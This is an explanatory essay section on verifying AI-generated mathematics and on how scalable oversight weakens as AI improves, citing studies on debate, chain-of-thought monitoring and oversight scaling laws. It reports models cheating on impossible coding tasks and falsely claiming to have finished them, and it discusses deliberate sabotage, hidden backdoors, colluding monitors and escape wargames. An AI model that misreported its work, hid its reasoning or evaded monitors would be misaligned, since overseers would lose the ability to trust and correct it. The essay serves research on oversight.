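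A dispute over the Connes result illustrates the difficulty. Within a day of publication, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. The formal statement included that property, so the question was whether the supporting results applied to the groups OpenAI had constructed. Others found an apparent mistake in the criticism, which looked machine-written, and some people asked language models to decide who was right. The dispute was still open when Kallel and El Louadi examined it in late August. In September, Sienicki and Sienicki cited a separate counterexample, also found with AI help, so the case against the conjecture no longer depends on OpenAI's proof alone.

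Mistakes in formal statements are common even when people write them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mismatches. The models found mistakes in 11 translations, and the researchers confirmed and corrected them. For seven other theorems, the published paper itself had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

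The October release had a simpler problem. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

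Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can fully automate this check. Before a program can compare a formal statement with an informal question, someone has to write the question formally, and then someone has to judge whether that new version is faithful. Their argument is right about a program like Lean's kernel, but the *Annals* experiment suggests that a language model can read both the formal and informal versions and find differences that human reviewers missed. An overseer who relies on the model still has to decide how far to trust it, though on a much smaller question than whether the entire proof is valid.

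### Is a checked proof enough?

Some mathematicians consider a proof's correctness settled if the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* discusses this view, on which a formalized AI solution also leaves nothing for a human to take responsibility for. Others think a proof nobody understands achieves rather little.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) makes the moderate case for understanding proofs. Cohn accepts that AI solutions may be correct and contain important new ideas, but says they are often so messy and poorly motivated that reading them is a miserable job for which mathematicians get little credit. Cohn had spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and was glad because the solution opened up lines of work for everyone else. By contrast, even if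 Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture is correct, it has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to understand it.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and deny that an unreadable machine-checked argument functions as a proof at all. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticizing, simplifying and reusing it. They now raise three objections to relying on Lean:

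- **Specification:** Somebody has to check the definitions, and good definitions can take generations. Euler's formula for solids, which sets corners minus edges plus faces equal to 2, works for a cube (8 − 12 + 6). It fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, where the answer is 0. Mathematicians needed about a century of argument to define the solids it covers.
- **Regress:** Trusting a checked proof means trusting the kernel, the software that built it and the computer it runs on. Errors in a shared library could also spread to every proof that uses it.
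- **Utility:** Even a perfect certificate conveys only that the statement is true. It does not give anyone a technique to use on another problem.

The first objection is serious, as the mistakes in formal statements confirm. It is a reason to examine the definitions, but not to discount proofs whose definitions have passed that examination. The second objection applies at least as strongly to human referees, who can be tired, share blind spots or drop a bar from a formula. Checking the proof with a second kernel removes some of the risk, though two kernels can also share a weakness.

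The third objection concerns what a proof is worth, even when it is correct. An engineer who wants to know whether a code can be broken may need only the answer, provided the formal statement describes the real code, but a mathematician usually wants to know why. Terence Tao observed in a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that machine-generated proofs can pass every test and still lack the insight that people gain by working a proof out. Even Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI named understanding as the models' current weakness in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026).

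But DeMillo and Lipton are too pessimistic about whether people can learn from these proofs. Mathematicians understood the Erdős result in a day and built on one of the August constructions within weeks. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) extracts possible new methods from 38 of the October results and uses one of them to prove a further theorem. Experts still need to review its judgments about what is new, because the literature searches behind them were incomplete.

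Understanding a proof also helps with oversight. Kallel and El Louadi note that anyone who follows a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so tends to notice if something is odd about the theorem's statement. When Lean checks the proof instead, that accidental check disappears, and somebody has to examine the statement deliberately. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) would welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

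DeMillo and Lipton suggest a test that would check both the theorem's statement and whether someone understands the proof. A company would pick one theorem and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain the proof, defend its definitions and answer questions from the audience. This would suit a few important results, but OpenAI would need speakers for 372 problems to present its October release this way, and each speaker would first have to understand the proof.

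## How the protocols weaken as reasoning improves

As AI systems make fewer mistakes, mistaken objections become a larger share of all objections, because reviewers have fewer real errors to find but misread as often as before. For example, one reviewer of OpenAI's August results raised an objection based on a misreading, which happened because software had dropped a bar from a formula. An overseer who acts on every objection will eventually do more harm than good.

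### The override threshold

Suppose a system answers questions with two options and is wrong on a share *e* of them. The overseer rejects a share *d* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones, and chooses the other option after each rejection. The overseer's accuracy is

(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ed*,

while someone who defers scores 1 − *e*. Overriding therefore beats deference only if

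*e* / (1 − *e*) > *f* / *d*.

This is the earlier condition for open debate, rearranged to give the error rate at which overriding stops helping. If the overseer rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, that rate is about 14%.

| System's error rate | Accuracy with deference | Accuracy with overriding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 84% |
| 14.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 88.5% |
| 2% | 98% | 89.4% |
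| 1% | 99% | 89.7% |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row. With overriding, accuracy can't exceed 90% however good the system becomes, because the overseer still rejects one right answer in ten. Catching more errors would hardly help, since at an error rate of 2%, even an overseer who caught every wrong answer would score only about 90%. For overriding not to lower accuracy at that error rate, an overseer who catches 60% of the wrong answers would have to reject no more than about 1.2% of the right ones.

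An overseer who knows the system's error rate can treat an objection as a reason to look again. After one objection, the probability that the answer is wrong is

*ed* / (*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

When a reviewer objects to an answer, the chance that the answer is wrong is 60% if the system errs on 20% of questions, but only 11% if it errs on 2%. In the 2% case, an independent objection from a second reviewer with the same detection and false-alarm rates would raise the chance to 42%, and one from a third would raise it to 82%. Objections from reviewers who share a misconception would add much less.

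Long arguments have the same problem. Take the earlier 20-step example, with a reader who catches 80% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, and cut the error rate per step from 5% to 0.5%:

- About 90% of the arguments are sound before anyone reads them (0.995²⁰).
- The reader accepts about 62% of them ([0.995 × 0.98 + 0.005 × 0.2]²⁰ = 0.9761²⁰).
- About 98% of the accepted arguments are sound.
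- Nearly four in five of the rejected arguments are sound too. At the old error rate it was about one in six.

The reader loses a third of the sound arguments in both cases. The share of arguments that are sound rises from 36% to 81% at the old error rate, but only from 90% to 98% at the new one.

### When review still pays

The threshold treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which the man who takes lithium would not. If he wrongly rejects good advice, he makes an unnecessary call to a pharmacist. If he accepts bad advice, he may end up in hospital. Let *H* be the harm he avoids by catching a wrong answer and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Leaving aside the time he spends reading, review pays if

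*H* / *C* > (1 − *e*)*f* / (*ed*).

If the rejection rates stay the same and the error rate is 2%, the protocol is worth using only when a missed error is at least about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. At an error rate of 0.1%, a missed error has to be about 170 times as bad. Lithium poisoning is probably worse than 170 phone calls, so the protocol is probably still worth using to prevent it, but not to catch a dull paragraph in a marketing email.

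With the phone call, the man also no longer has to switch to the other option himself when he rejects an answer. Suppose every objection sends the answer to an expert who is always right. If the system errs 2% of the time, the expert sees 11% of the answers, and accuracy rises from 98% to 99.2%. The overseer who lowered accuracy to 89% by overriding the system can therefore raise it by asking someone else, as long as someone more reliable is available.

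*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expects this to be the central case for some time. People could judge almost any single action by an early powerful system if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes too many actions for them to do this each time. For example, if an AI agent submits a change to a large codebase, a programmer could determine whether it contains a security hole by studying the code, the tests and everything the agent did along the way, but nobody has time to do that for every change. On this view, an oversight protocol is useful if it gives better verdicts for the same amount of human time.

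The essay distinguishes two ways an overseer can fall short. It may be unable to produce enough verdicts within the budget, or it may produce them too late, for instance leaving agents idle while they wait for permission to act. The essay also acknowledges that some actions could be so subtle that checking one would use up a whole project's budget. For those actions, it makes no difference whether the overseer lacks the budget to check them or the ability to understand them.

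An average error rate is also a poor measure of the risk from a system that chooses when to be wrong. Suppose a system gives deliberately harmful advice once in 10,000 answers, always where it will do the most damage. Deferring to it would look almost perfect if judged by error rate. Review is more valuable here than the rate suggests, because one confirmed act of sabotage is a reason to distrust everything else the system has produced. If a reviewer catches each harmful answer with probability 60%, the chance that three in a row get through is about 6%. But if the reviewer also wrongly flags 10% of good answers, somebody would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms in every 10,000 answers, closely enough to tell sabotage from a misreading.

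### The mistakes that survive

The calculations so far assume that the overseer keeps catching the same share of errors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect that share to fall. The paper, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines the plan to have AI agents take over AI safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

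Suppose the system that is wrong 20% of the time makes two kinds of mistake. The first occurs on 12.5% of questions, and the reviewer catches 90% of these mistakes. The second occurs on 7.5% of questions, and the reviewer catches 10%. Overall, the reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, as before. Training then reduces the first kind to 0.5% of questions and the second to 1.5%. The system's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, but the reviewer now catches only 30% of its mistakes, despite being as good as before at catching each kind. The override threshold, which is the error rate needed to justify overriding the system, therefore rises from 14% to 25%.

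Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, drew a comparison with the board game Go in a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He said that a program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, said that playing too many weak opponents had the same effect on him. Something similar happened in the debate-training experiment with mathematics problems, where a solver rewarded by a weaker judge learned to impersonate the judge.

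Current models sometimes try to pass off failures as successes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These figures are good evidence that training leaves models inclined to make their work look successful. They are weaker evidence that reviewers can no longer spot the failures because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

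An AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. In one hypothetical case, an agent designs a test of whether a model is secretly working against its developers and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can read the file name, the name reveals the test's purpose. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer might check the statistics carefully but not the file name.

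How much this matters depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, in which experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Proving a theorem in Lean is crisp, because the kernel catches invalid steps equally well however capable the system is. Judging whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much larger one is fuzzy. On some fuzzy questions human judgment is also systematically wrong, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether. Later experiments exposed that error, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

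Reviewers can go wrong even when all the evidence they see is correct. Suppose ten AI-written papers each double the odds that a new model is safe, and the reviewer starts at 50%. If the papers are independent, the reviewer should end up 99.9% sure. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, they may be worth little more than one paper, which would justify only 67% confidence. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, and they can write papers much faster than anyone can work out which assumptions the papers share.

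Debate and similar protocols are supposed to help by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, and that existing protocols have no satisfactory way of recombining answers whose errors are related. Breaking up the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard whether this is so as an open question for AI safety research. Their case rests mostly on argument, and they propose experiments to test it, including one in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another searches for them with AI help.

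### Persuasion

An overseer can also accept a wrong answer because the system argues well for it. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the advisor disagreed with the participant on the last question, so we can calculate how often people resisted good and bad advice.

| Advisor | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 67% | 35% | 34% |
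| GPT-5 | 37% | 22% | 37% |

The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. The threshold is almost the same in both rows because people were less likely to reject GPT-5's answers, whether true or false. But the share of false answers they rejected fell by nearly half. The threshold only compares overriding with deference, and a persuasive system makes the two more alike. Someone who questions the system for an hour and believes everything it says scores exactly as well as someone who always defers.

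An opponent can change this. In the hidden-story debates, more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate. But those debaters could show the judge verified quotations, and that protection is not available when the dispute is about which experiment to run next.

### Reasoning the overseer cannot read

Leading models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read it, or have another model monitor it, for signs that the system is cheating or planning to mislead. Checking an argument that the system wrote for the overseer is different, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what the system was thinking. Losing access to the chain of thought therefore matters most where the overseer has to worry about deliberate errors.

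*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of several leading models, found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. OpenAI had also found it reassuring that models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when told to. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined with more training after the initial stage or more time to think.

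In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. When Astra misbehaved, its chain of thought contained less evidence of it. More capable models may also be able to solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down, which would leave a monitor with less to read.

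Developers could also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. If they penalize the model for taking shortcuts during training and mistakenly apply the penalty to its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking just as many without mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning could not tell which had happened.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies a related danger, in which the reward does not match what the developer wants. It lists several others:

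- Developers may train a model against the monitor, which teaches it to write reasoning the monitor likes.
- The reasoning may leak into what the developers grade.
- Models may come to reason in their internal activations instead of in words.
- Habits that a model learns for its graded answers may spread to its ungraded reasoning, because the same model writes both.

A monitor can fail in other ways even if the reasoning stays honest. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, each with its own warning indicator. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which a weak monitor may fail to do and a monitor that colludes with the model will not do. If each condition held independently in 95% of cases, all five would hold in only 77%. When several indicators give a warning at once, the paper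 recommends looking at the earliest broken condition to find where monitoring first failed.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, says an overseer needs to be able to monitor models, audit them before release and investigate incidents afterwards. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities about how these three abilities are likely to change. In a separate personal note, Taylor described present oversight as decent. Overseers can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, for instance by reading their reasoning or because the models admit it. Auditors can also usually find a hidden goal that researchers have built into a model, if the model is aware of the goal, by examining its internals or writing the beginning of its reply for it. But Taylor thinks this may be an "easy-mode" that will end as models get better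 at evading oversight and do work that people find harder to understand.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on how far the overseer lags behind. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Language models played every pairing, and each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

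1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off once the model played perfectly. The last stage occurs, for example, in a game where two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, so extra intelligence doesn't help a player who has worked this out. Programs written by various models roughly followed the expected pattern.

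Four other games represented oversight more directly:

| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player secretly eliminating them. | Both sides improve, Guards faster. | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the correct side. | Judges improve, debaters stay level. | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden flaw in a program. | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster. | 10.0% |
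| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story. | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay roughly level. | 9.4% |

The last column concerns nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Whether it helps to split the gap into smaller steps depends on the game. Suppose Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched, and skill rises point for point with general ability. Across a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps of 200 succeed 6% of the time. If Guards have a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%. A chain of overseers is therefore most useful where the task already favors overseeing over evading.

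Engels and colleagues consider debate the most promising of the four, because judges became better at it while stronger debaters did not win more often. Two equally persuasive opponents seem to cancel each other out, which fits the hidden-story results. On one of their four question sets, however, neither judges nor debaters changed much. If the estimate of 51.7% refers to a single debate, it is also barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other rather than cooperate to fool the judge.

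The figure for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks. More capable Houdinis did better mainly because they wrote working programs more often. Among backdoors that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard. Even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, so the estimate of 10% for Guards presumably extends the fitted lines well beyond the games the models played. But the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, whereas a real attacker could spread one across many files.

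Wargames is the weakest evidence of the four. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. It repeatedly reused stock material, including a scientist with the same name in 12% of the transcripts. Describing an escape to a sympathetic narrator is also much easier than carrying one out.

All the players were models from 2025 or earlier, and a chatbot's popularity with voters is a rough measure of its intelligence. The four percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts. The ordering of the games is probably more useful, as is the finding that estimated success fell further when the systems under oversight were stronger.

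### Whether oversight can keep pace

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, at ILIAD III, an AI alignment conference. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records that they began by taking turns stating beliefs, with the listener raising his hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky first claimed that aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

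Yudkowsky makes his broader case in *The Problem*, an essay he co-wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025). They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they call for governments to prevent it. One of their premises is that AI systems don't stay at the human level for long. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI progresses as quickly in other fields, researchers will have little time to test an oversight protocol on systems that are only slightly better than its users. AI progress in mathematics was almost as fast in 2026, though proof checkers gave mathematicians an unusually good way to keep up.

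Irving is not confident about present methods either. "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale," he told 80,000 Hours. He expects a "phase shift" when systems pass human ability, because all the evidence so far comes from models whose work people can still judge. He also doubts that good behavior will simply carry over. Years ago, he worked on a DeepMind model that had learned not to make racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

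Obfuscated arguments, which have flaws that neither debater can find, may become a serious obstacle only with stronger models, so the problem may not appear in today's experiments. According to Irving, current models can sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy decays, while people can argue for hours. Irving thinks any form of scalable oversight could run into obfuscated arguments, including methods in which a model critiques its own work.

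Unlike Yudkowsky, Irving thinks people could still find methods that work. He describes a possible "basin of attraction", in which a system that starts out well enough behaved helps to supervise its successors and pulls them toward better behavior. A system that starts outside the basin would pull them toward worse behavior. If this is right, an oversight protocol can be imperfect as long as it is good enough when people stop being able to check the results. Irving wants companies to slow down now, partly because the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't.

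According to Patel (2026), Paul Christiano, another of debate's inventors, expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. People would then have to judge a solution they could not have found, which is the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

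Irving proposes to rely heavily on mathematics. His new research organization, Resolution, plans to have AI systems develop theories of when oversight works, because a computer can check a proof even if no person could have written it. That would keep much of the research in the one field where checking has kept up with AI systems' abilities. However, the proofs would be about simplified models of AI, so someone would still have to judge whether a real system satisfies the proofs' assumptions.
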